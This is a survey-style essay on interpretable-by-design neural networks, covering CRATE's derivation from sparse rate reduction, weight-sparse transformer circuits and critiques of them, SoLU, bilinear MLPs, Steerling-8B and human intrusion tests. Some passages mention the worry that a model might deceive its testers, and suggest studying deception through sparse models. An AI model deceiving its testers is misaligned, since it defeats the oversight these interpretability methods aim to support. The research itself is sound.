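Unrolled ISTA processes each input separately. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens (pieces of words or patches of an image) and passes information between them. Each layer has an attention block, which adds to each token a weighted average of information from the others, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each token separately. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), Yu, Buchanan and colleagues in Yi Ma's group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for an objective whose optimisation would produce both blocks. They named their network CRATE, for "coding-rate transformer".

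Let Z be a matrix whose N columns are tokens of d numbers each. Its coding rate is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/(Nε²)) ZZᵀ).

With logarithms to base 2, this estimates the number of bits per token needed to store the tokens to within an error ε, if they come from a single Gaussian distribution. Tokens that point in many directions take more bits to store. For two tokens of length 1 in two dimensions and ε = 0.1, the rate is 6.7 bits per token if they are perpendicular and 3.8 if they are identical.

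The model also has K subspaces of p dimensions each. The columns of Uₖ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span subspace k, so UₖᵀZ gives the tokens' coordinates within it. The compression term adds up the coding rates in all the subspaces:

Rᶜ(Z) = ½ Σₖ log det(I + γGₖ), with Gₖ = (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) and γ = p/(Nε²).

Gₖ lists the inner products of all pairs of tokens within subspace k. The full objective, sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

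R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀,

where ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries. R(Z) is large when the tokens as a whole are varied, and Rᶜ(Z) is small when they are compact within the subspaces. A good solution might put patches of sky in one subspace and patches of fur in another, perpendicular to the first. Rotating the tokens and subspaces together changes neither rate, which is the same ambiguity that low-rank factorisation has. The sparsity term fixes the axes.

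### From the objective to a layer

Each CRATE layer first takes a step to reduce Rᶜ and then a step to make the tokens sparse. The exact gradient of the compression term is

γ Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ(I + γGₖ)⁻¹.

Computing the inverses is expensive, and the gradient does not yet look like attention. Yu and colleagues get from one to the other by making five changes:

1. They replace (I + γGₖ)⁻¹ with I − γGₖ. This is accurate only if γGₖ is small. If it were the number 0.1, the two expressions would give 0.91 and 0.9, but for the number 3 they would give 0.25 and −2.
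2. They replace Gₖ with softmax(Gₖ), which turns each token's inner products into positive weights that add up to 1. Their reason is that a token should be compressed together with tokens from its own subspace. This is a design choice, because no algebra leads from one expression to the other.
3. They replace Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ with Z, which is exact if the subspaces are perpendicular to each other and together fill the whole space. A gradient step of size κ then gives (1 − κγ)Z + κγ² Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ softmax(Gₖ).
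4. They drop the factor 1 − κγ, so that the old tokens enter the sum at full strength.
5. In the network they actually train, they replace the outer matrices Uₖ with a separately learned matrix W.

The result is multi-head attention with one head per subspace. A standard transformer learns separate matrices to compute each head's queries, keys and values, but CRATE uses Uₖᵀ for all three.

The second half of the layer should reduce λ‖Z‖₀ − R(Z). This takes three more simplifications:

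1. They assume a square dictionary D whose atoms are nearly perpendicular. Rewriting the tokens in terms of D then barely changes R(Z), so they leave that term out.
2. They replace the number of nonzero entries with the L1 norm, allow some reconstruction error and require non-negative weights.
3. They take a single ISTA step, and use the tokens Y from the attention block both as the data and as the starting code. The layer's output is ReLU(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ), where η is the step size.

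This expression replaces the multilayer perceptron. Its output differs considerably from a sparse code in the usual sense. If the atoms are perpendicular, the first two terms in the brackets equal (1 − η)Y + ηDᵀY. With the default step size of 0.1, the layer therefore applies its threshold to a mixture of 90% old tokens and 10% new code. A square dictionary also has no more atoms than dimensions, so it cannot separate features stored in superposition. Yu and colleagues suggest overcomplete dictionaries as future work.

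### Accuracy and cost

CRATE has far fewer parameters than a standard vision transformer (ViT) of the same width and depth, because each layer reuses its matrices. CRATE-Base has 22.8 million parameters and ViT-Base has 86.5 million, so the group compared CRATE-Base with the smaller ViT-Small. A longer paper with the same main title, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?* (2023), added experiments on self-supervised learning, using DINO, a method of training on images without labels, and on language, using GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

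| Test | CRATE | Standard transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet accuracy, trained with labels | 70.8% (22.8M parameters) | 72.4% (22.1M) |
| ImageNet accuracy, linear classifier on DINO features | 67.4% (22.8M) | 75.6% (22.1M) |
| GLUE average | 74.4 (61M) | 77.5 (41M) |
| Next-word loss, average of four text collections (lower is better) | 4.61 (60M) | 4.25 (64M) |

The gap is small for supervised classification and larger elsewhere. On OpenWebText, one of the four text collections, CRATE's loss was 3.37 and the standard model's was 3.04, so the geometric mean of the probabilities CRATE gave to the correct next token was about 28 per cent lower. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 gave "Mary" a probability of 59 per cent. CRATE, with half as many parameters, gave "Mary" 28 per cent and "the" slightly more.

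The small gap on ImageNet somewhat understates how far CRATE trails standard transformers. CRATE-Base is twice as wide as ViT-Small and applies its dictionary several times per layer, so it needs roughly one and a half times as many multiplications per image. Larger versions of CRATE also gained little accuracy. CRATE-Large, with 77.6 million parameters, reached 71.3 per cent, slightly less than the 71.5 per cent of a standard transformer with 5.7 million parameters. The standard networks in this comparison also had a basic training procedure. By 2021, Touvron and colleagues had trained a network the same size as ViT-Small to 79.8 per cent, using heavier data augmentation. Ma's group says it was not trying to match the best results and chose the simplest design at every point.

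Pre-training on the 14 million images of the full ImageNet collection raised CRATE-Base's accuracy to 79.5 per cent. A 2024 follow-up by Yang, Li and colleagues, *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, raised this to 83.2 per cent, and a larger model reached 85.1 per cent. They gave each layer an overcomplete dictionary, a second dictionary to convert the code back into tokens, and a connection that adds the block's input to its output. These changes make the block more closely resemble the multilayer perceptron it was supposed to replace, and add back many of the parameters that CRATE had saved.

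### Do trained layers follow the objective?

The form of CRATE's layers comes from sparse rate reduction, but the network is not trained on that objective. Backpropagation adjusts every Uₖ, W and D to reduce the task loss, and the published pseudocode includes nothing to keep the subspaces or atoms orthogonal. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the trained layers still compress and sparsify.

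Yu and colleagues measured compression and sparsity on 1,000 ImageNet images. In most layers of the trained network, the compression term and the share of nonzero entries were both lower than in the layer before. The last layer was less sparse, which they attribute to the classifier that follows it. Untrained networks did much worse on both measures. The learned subspaces were nearly perpendicular to each other, especially in later layers.

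These results are encouraging, but the compression measurements don't establish that each attention block compresses its tokens. Every layer has its own subspaces, and the researchers measured the tokens leaving each attention block against that block's subspaces. A lower value at layer 6 than at layer 5 could mean that the tokens became more compact, or only that layer 6 has different subspaces. Testing whether a block compresses requires comparing the tokens before and after it using the same subspaces.

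In *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) built a network of 12 attention steps with random perpendicular subspaces and no sparsifying steps, and gave it 196 random tokens. Every step increased the compression term it was supposed to reduce. Hu, Zou and Xu work outside Ma's group, but at the University of Hong Kong, where Ma also has a post.

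The reason is the dropped factor 1 − κγ. Take a single token with value 1, a single subspace, and κ = γ = 1. The exact gradient step shrinks the token to 0.5. With the approximate inverse, the gradient is zero and the token stays at 1. Dropping the factor then gives the old token full weight, so the step doubles it to 2 and raises its coding rate from 0.5 to 1.16 bits.

Hu and colleagues explain the general case through the eigenvalues of I + γGₖ, which are all at least 1. The compression term adds up ½ log v over these eigenvalues v, and near 1 the logarithm is approximately (v − 1) − ½(v − 1)². Reducing the whole expression makes the eigenvalues smaller. CRATE's step discards the part that comes from v − 1 and keeps the part that comes from −½(v − 1)², which gets smaller when the eigenvalues grow. They then trained four versions of the network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections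 of small photographs:

| Attention step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As derived, with Uₖ as the output matrices | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| The same with its sign reversed, so that it compresses | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| As derived, but with the output matrix transposed | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| With a separately learned output matrix W, as in CRATE | 86.7% | 62.4% |

Reversing the sign improved accuracy, which is good evidence that compression is useful. But the two most accurate versions depart from the derivation, and nobody has given a mathematical reason for either departure. Yu and colleagues similarly found that CRATE-Base's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.8 to 63.3 per cent when they restored the Uₖ in place of W, so a good part of CRATE's accuracy comes from a component that the theory doesn't explain.

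The complete layers, which include the sparsifying step, behaved better than attention alone. In untrained networks, Hu and colleagues found that the full objective improved over roughly the first nine of the 12 layers and then got worse. They suspect that the ReLU does some of the compressing. Training then made the objective worse at nearly every layer, perhaps because the untrained network compresses so much that it loses information the task requires. Ma's group had reported that training improves both compression and sparsity. The two teams used different images, and only Hu and colleagues included R(Z) in their measure, so the results are hard to compare directly. The algebra of the attention step is the stronger part of the criticism because it does not depend on the choice of images or measure.

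The objective seems to be related to performance. Hu and colleagues trained 64 models with different settings and compared 23 measures that might predict how much worse a model does on new images than on its training images. At one of the two network widths, sparse rate reduction had the highest overall rank correlation, 0.445, just ahead of a standard measure based on classification margins, at 0.415. Adding the objective to the training loss raised the accuracy of all four versions, but CRATE itself gained only 0.12 percentage points on each data set.

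Ma's group acknowledged from the start that its approximations were simple, and argued that any part of the network could be replaced by another with the same conceptual role. This is a good answer to the complaint that the approximations are crude, but it doesn't answer Hu and colleagues, because an attention step that expands the tokens doesn't have the same role as one that compresses them. In their 2026 textbook, Buchanan and colleagues still interpret transformers as optimisation algorithms that improve compression step by step.

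### What "mathematically fully interpretable" means

Yu and colleagues call CRATE's objective, architecture and learned representation "mathematically fully interpretable". The claim is most convincing for the architecture, because a CRATE layer has a stated purpose and researchers can measure whether the layer achieves it. Hu and colleagues did so and found a mistake, but being able to check is still an advantage over an ordinary transformer, whose layers have no stated purpose.

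Knowing what a layer optimises does not reveal what its learned subspaces and atoms represent. PCA, for example, has a simple objective and an exact solution, but its components for image patches are uninformative waves. CRATE-Base has 144 subspaces and 9,216 atoms, split evenly across 12 layers, and the derivation doesn't establish what any of them represents. The individual columns of Uₖ have no fixed meaning, because rotating them within their subspace, along with the matching columns of W, leaves the layer's output unchanged. In Lipton's terms, CRATE offers some algorithmic transparency but not decomposability.

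Ma's group also looked for meaning in the trained networks. According to the longer paper, the attention maps of a CRATE network trained only to classify images often outline the main object, such as an animal, against its background. Standard vision transformers did this when trained with DINO but not when trained with labels. The group also tested the maps on 5,000 photographs from the COCO data set, using an automatic procedure to turn the maps into object outlines, so the finding doesn't rest only on hand-picked pictures.

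The maps suggest that CRATE's structure makes it more likely to separate objects from backgrounds. But they have the same limitation as Rudin's saliency maps, because a network that misclassified a dog as a wolf could produce the same outline.

In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), Bai and Ma reported that neurons in CRATE-based language models scored up to 103 per cent higher than those in standard models on automated measures of interpretability. These scores are better evidence that the models are interpretable than CRATE's mathematical derivation is, but the models were small and 103 per cent was the largest improvement among several measures.

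In the preface to their textbook, Buchanan, Ma and their colleagues write that poor understanding of powerful AI systems has led to increasing "hype and fears in society", and that a principled approach to intelligence is needed more than ever. They present the book as evidence that intelligence can be studied scientifically and mathematically, and expect their framework to lead to simpler and more efficient networks. It has already produced networks with fewer parameters, though they are somewhat less accurate.

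Deriving a transformer's layers from sparse rate reduction doesn't show what the trained model has learned. The objective would be the same whether or not the model had learned to deceive, so the derivation doesn't help someone who worries that a model might deceive its testers, which is one of the specific fears discussed in AI safety. The derivation may well make neural networks seem less mysterious, and some of the public's more general fear probably comes from mystery.

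## Language models trained with sparse or low-rank parts

Another way to get a readable model is to train an ordinary transformer under constraints that leave it with fewer connections or simpler parts. Because the purpose of each layer isn't derived in advance, researchers have to examine the trained network for evidence that it is readable, as they did with the neurons of CRATE language models.

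Sparse codes limit how many atoms are active at once. But each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of channels, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, so knowing which few neurons are active still doesn't show how one affects the next. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead. They trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels. This discourages the network from spreading a concept over many channels, because every neuron that used the concept would need a connection to each one.

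### Removing most of the connections

Training starts with a dense network, in which any weight can be nonzero. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it kept two weights from a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2, only 0.9 and −1.2 would remain. The number of weights kept falls over the first half of training until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A removed weight can return because the next step still computes an update for it, and the program keeps it if the update makes it large enough.

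K-SVD puts a similar hard limit on the code for each input, but here the limit applies to the network's connections, which are the same for every input. Gao and colleagues limited activity only mildly, keeping the largest quarter of the values wherever a layer reads or writes. They also gave the model one dense part, a table that scores each token based on the token just before it. The table is easy to read and leaves the sparse weights free for harder patterns. They trained the models on Python code generated by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Most of the models had eight layers and took in up to 256 tokens at a time.

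### Isolating a circuit

To see whether the models were easier to read, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes one channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. The search, called pruning, works as follows:

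1. Give every node a switch. A node that is switched off always outputs its average value over the training text.
2. Adjust the switches to reduce the model's loss on the task plus a penalty for each node left on. The network's own weights stay fixed.
3. Keep the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

The circuits were sufficient for their tasks, since the model could still do each task when every node outside the circuit was switched off. They were also necessary, since switching off only the circuit's nodes ruined performance. At any given task loss, they were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Part of this gap arises because Gao and colleagues measured size by counting edges, and in a dense model almost every possible connection is an edge.

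### A circuit that closes strings

One circuit determines in three steps whether a string in a Python program should end with a single or double quotation mark. It has only 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first layer respond. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer looks back over the earlier tokens. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match. In this head the query is a constant positive number and the key comes from the first neuron, so the head attends to the opening mark.
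3. The head copies a "value" from the token it attends to, and this value comes from the second neuron. The output is therefore positive after a double mark and negative after a single one, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them, so the same parts may also have other functions. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on ordinary training text and found that some, but not all, kept a single meaning.

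A second circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, allowed a stronger test because its mechanism could be used to predict mistakes. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. The same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and a stray open bracket in a comment should make it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Both attacks worked. The long-list attack worked on the whole, unpruned model and even on dense models of similar ability.

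This is very good evidence that the explanation is right, at least for this circuit. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They could describe the main steps of the circuit that tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, but thought those steps would be hard to find without knowing the task beforehand.

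### Capability, size and cost

When Gao and colleagues kept a model's size fixed and allowed fewer nonzero weights, its circuits became smaller and easier to read, but it predicted code less well. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, since a wider model has more possible places for connections and fewer connections per neuron. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and more training data generally made circuits larger even as it lowered the loss.

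The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that do this and about 60 trillion elsewhere, and scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the faster units. Better software and training methods could recover some of the lost efficiency, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match dense ones. When announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao repeated that the method is unlikely ever to be used to train frontier models directly. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao called having to train a new model a downside, but an acceptable one because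 the approach makes the circuits so clean.

Gao and colleagues therefore want to use sparse models to study existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention block and every multilayer perceptron (MLP). A bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose code is the sparse model's activations. The training loss penalises translation errors. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest.

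Gao and colleagues then edited the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the edit to a dense model with four layers. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both features were hand-picked, the model was tiny, and successful steering doesn't show that the dense model uses the same circuit. The researchers suggest building bridges between sparse and dense models for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than translating everything a frontier model does.

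### Circuits that the network does not use

Choosing which of thousands of nodes to switch off is a kind of training, so it might produce a working circuit that the full network never uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, looked for such circuits in small models trained on simple English stories. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense model, held up on two of three tasks. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the difference doesn't depend on counting edges. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

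Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a phrase about a male character and "when" after one about a female character. Pruning still found about 30 nodes that performed the task with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Circuits for sensible tasks could be misleading too. In one test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. Drori pruned it using only sentences with one male and one female name, for which "match the first name" and "choose the opposite of the second" give the same answer. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, so it can't have been relying on the "opposite" rule. Many of the pruned circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability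 on these sentences. Some nodes also changed their role, including one that signalled the first name's gender at the end of the sentence in the pruned model but not in the full model.

Drori set the switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun. Gao and colleagues used averages, and their bracket circuit predicted the full model's mistakes, which a spurious circuit would be unlikely to do. The criticism therefore applies mainly to circuits that nobody has tested on new cases, including most of those behind the 16-fold figure. Drori stresses that the criticism concerns the pruning method, so it leaves open whether sparse training makes networks more readable. One reader of the post proposed switching off random or adversarially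 chosen groups of nodes outside the circuit, so that pruning could not rely on errors that happen to cancel.

### Explaining single weights

A circuit describes what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a single weight has one explanation that works across all of a model's training text. They automated the test:

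1. Set one weight to zero and find the places in a body of text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those passages to another language model, which proposes up to 100 rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short computer program, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".
3. Restore the weight only where the rule holds and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Then restore it only where the rule does not hold.

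Suppose the loss is 2.3000 with the weight and 2.3010 without it. If restoring the weight only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.3001, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold lowers the loss to 2.3008, those places account for 20 per cent. A rule passes if the first figure is at least 75 per cent, the second is at most 25 per cent, and the rule holds at no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes rules that are always true, which would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

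The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed. The ten-sample test is the strictest because a weight's average score must be reliably high on text that was not used to choose the rule.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
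| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The Python model comes from Gao and colleagues, and the two story models come from Drori. The story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. The conference listing for the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. These are the results on one new sample. The full paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which doesn't match any of the columns.

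The method can also reveal detail that a label for a whole neuron misses. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, but its nine input weights have different functions, with separate weights for numbers of one, two and three digits.

The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. They can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight counts as unexplained if it depends on something broader, such as whether a passage is about a person. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but never changed the ranking of the four models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of weights in sparse models have an explanation if the zeros are counted. This is little help to an overseer, because the nonzero weights produce all of the behaviour, and about 85 per cent of those in the best model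 have no reliable rule.

### Constraining neurons, codes and attention

Barez and colleagues classify such training methods by whether they make features, weights or attention sparse. An early attempt at sparse features was the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Softmax Linear Units*. It replaces the nonlinear function in each MLP with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

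so that each neuron's input is multiplied by a share that favours the largest inputs. With four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). A single strong neuron keeps 95 per cent of its signal and two weak ones keep 37 per cent each. This penalises a network for spreading a feature over several neurons.

In blinded tests, SoLU increased the share of neurons that people could easily match to a concept, according to Anthropic's summary of *Softmax Linear Units*. But SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the activations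 and divides by their standard deviation.

Normalisation can undo the effect of SoLU. SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but normalisation turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). Mixed features can therefore pass through as they would without SoLU when no neuron is strongly active. Elhage and colleagues came to think that this explained at least part of the recovered performance, and that SoLU might make some features readable while hiding others more deeply. Changes like SoLU may also be less necessary than researchers had assumed, since Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

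Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) put dictionaries inside the network in *Codebook Features*. At each layer, their method selects the few vectors, or codes, in a learned codebook that are closest in direction to the activation, and passes on only their sum. Unlike a sparse autoencoder fitted after training, the codebook leaves no remainder for later layers to use. They fine-tuned language models of up to 410 million parameters with a modest loss of performance, and could change the topic of the generated text by switching on particular codes. Because a code is either present or absent, the network needs several codes to represent different strengths of the same feature. The calculations between codebooks also remain dense.

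Attention seems easier to constrain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make attention sparse in already trained models while keeping their original loss. The calculations for a task were then concentrated in a few attention heads and connections. The work mostly did not address the MLPs, and it is unknown whether training with sparse attention from the start would produce different circuits. The paper's impact statement includes a warning against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of behaviour.

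### Reading low-rank structure from the weights

The nonlinear function in an ordinary MLP makes it hard to tell from the weights how inputs affect outputs, so researchers usually have to run data through it. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied an MLP without this function. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input, (w·x)(v·x). Any output is then

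y = xᵀBx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …,

where the symmetric matrix B comes directly from the weights and shows how each pair of inputs interacts. The vectors qᵢ are its eigenvectors and the numbers λᵢ its eigenvalues. If only a few eigenvalues are large, B is close to low-rank and a few directions account for the output.

Pearce and colleagues found that low-rank matrices approximate many sparse autoencoder features in language models well, particularly when the features are strongly active. They also see a possible benefit for safety. Because the analysis covers all the weights, it may be possible to prove a limit on how much the interactions outside a known circuit can change a layer's output, which tests on sample inputs can't do.

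A low-rank description can still be hard to interpret. Take an output that is simply x₁x₂, which is large when both inputs are. The method describes it as

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²,

with two eigenvectors that each mix both inputs. A person would find "both inputs are present" easier to understand. Eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, as principal components do, whether or not the network's concepts are. Pearce and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees each eigenvector a single meaning, and suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the weights instead.

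The research project CompInterp (2025) combines neural networks with tensor methods, which extend matrix factorisation to tables with more than two dimensions. It promises "inherently interpretable AI without sacrificing performance", but its website gives no measurements to support this. The project was still extending its methods to transformers in 2025.

### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has built a much larger language model to be interpretable by design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Ordinary transformer layers compute a final activation h, which the model then writes as

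h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of atoms for more than 33,000 named concepts, u is a weighted sum of about 100,000 unnamed atoms, and ε is the remainder. At each position, the finished model uses at most 32 named atoms and 128 unnamed ones. Because the last layer is linear, each word's score is the sum of the contributions from the atoms and the remainder. A low-rank factorisation of rank 256 makes the table of unnamed atoms about 15 times smaller.

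Guide Labs chose the names of the concepts before training. An automatic annotator tagged the training text with these concepts, and Guide Labs trained Steerling to detect them. Steerling also learns by filling in masked words, so researchers can mask a word to measure its influence without giving the model unfamiliar input. Madsen's 2024 paper had recommended fitting models to an explanation method in this way.

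Madsen, Ismail and colleagues emphasise that the sum is exact, but this is only because they define ε as whatever the atoms leave out. The last activation of any network could be written this way with any dictionary. The important measure is how much the atoms contribute. After the second stage of training, atoms supplied 88 per cent of the total size of the contributions to the scores, though this figure combines named and unnamed atoms. Removing the remainder would have raised it to 100 per cent but reduced performance too much. The readable part also contains only about 4 per cent of the parameters. As in Rudin's bird classifier, an opaque network computes the weights on the readable parts.

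The average test scores below, in per cent, compare Steerling with open models of about the same size from 2023 to 2025. LLaDA fills in masked words, as Steerling does, while the other open models predict one word after another.

| Model | Base model, 7 tests | After instruction training, 6 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
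| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model's average score is about 10 per cent below the mean of the other models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. After instruction training, the gap is about 26 per cent. Some of the gap is probably unrelated to interpretability. The first stage of training included little mathematics and code, and for much of that stage the program masked so many words that the model lost general knowledge, which it later regained.

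Experiments with smaller models isolate the effect of the concept atoms better, because Guide Labs trained these models on the same data with and without them. The atoms caused a small penalty that did not grow with model size, but it is uncertain whether this holds for large models. In the smallest models, with about 10 million parameters, the concept atoms and the layers that detect them took up 89 per cent of the parameters. The fitted curves also imply that adding concepts would lower the best achievable loss of a next-word model from 1.86 to 1.19, which is hard to believe because the concepts constrain the model.

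Named atoms should make a model easy to steer, since researchers can add a concept's direction to the activations. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, a language model rated how strongly the resulting text expressed the concept and how well it read. On a combined scale from 0 to 2, steering the first version of Steerling scored 1.02, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Steering had no effect at any strength for about a third of the concepts. Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to its atoms, which raised the steering score to 1.15, about the same as the first version's score with prompting.

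## Studies of whether people can understand the atoms

Unlike Steerling's named concepts, the atoms of most dictionaries have no labels, so someone has to work out what each one means. Researchers can test whether people understand the atoms more fairly by choosing atoms without regard to how they look and asking people a question that has a right answer, because it is easy to illustrate a method with only the few atoms that look best.

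### Finding the word that does not belong

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, designed a test of this kind for topic models. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of word probabilities. The probability of word w in document d is

p(w | d) = Σₜ p(w | t) p(t | d),

summed over the topics t. The model therefore writes a large table of words and documents as the product of two thin tables with no negative entries, much as non-negative matrix factorisation does.

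In the word-intrusion test, readers see a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. Most people quickly spot the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the topic has no clear meaning, they have to guess and are right about one time in six.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs, answered each question. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, the word that didn't belong, although the model had put it in the topic.

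The correlated topic model, which lets some topics tend to occur together, best predicted the words of unseen documents in five of six comparisons, but its topics generally did worst with human readers. This may be partly because the test's intruder sometimes comes from a closely related topic, which makes it harder to spot. The differences in fit were also small, at most about 5 per cent in the probability of a typical word. The result is a good reason not to assume that the best-fitting factorisation is the most readable, though it doesn't establish that good fit makes topics unreadable.

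### Sparse and dense word vectors

Other researchers applied the same test to word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. Dictionary learning can turn dense word vectors, whose numbers are usually all nonzero, into sparse codes. To test one atom, researchers sort the vocabulary by the atom's weight in each word's code, take the top four or five words and add an intruder.

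*Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) used an L1 penalty and non-negative weights, and compared the result with dense vectors from the singular value decomposition. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) learned overcomplete dictionaries for four sets of existing vectors. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) trained a kind of sparse autoencoder and compared it with Faruqui's method. In each study, three people answered every question. The table gives the share of intruders they found.

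| Study and sparse method | Dense vectors | Sparse vectors | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murphy and colleagues, 300 dimensions | 46% | 92% | 17% |
| Faruqui and colleagues | 57% | 71% | 20% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, Faruqui's method on GloVe vectors | 23% | 28% | 20% |
| The same on word2vec vectors | 26% | 42% | 20% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, SPINE on GloVe vectors | 23% | 68% | 20% |
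| The same on word2vec vectors | 26% | 75% | 20% |

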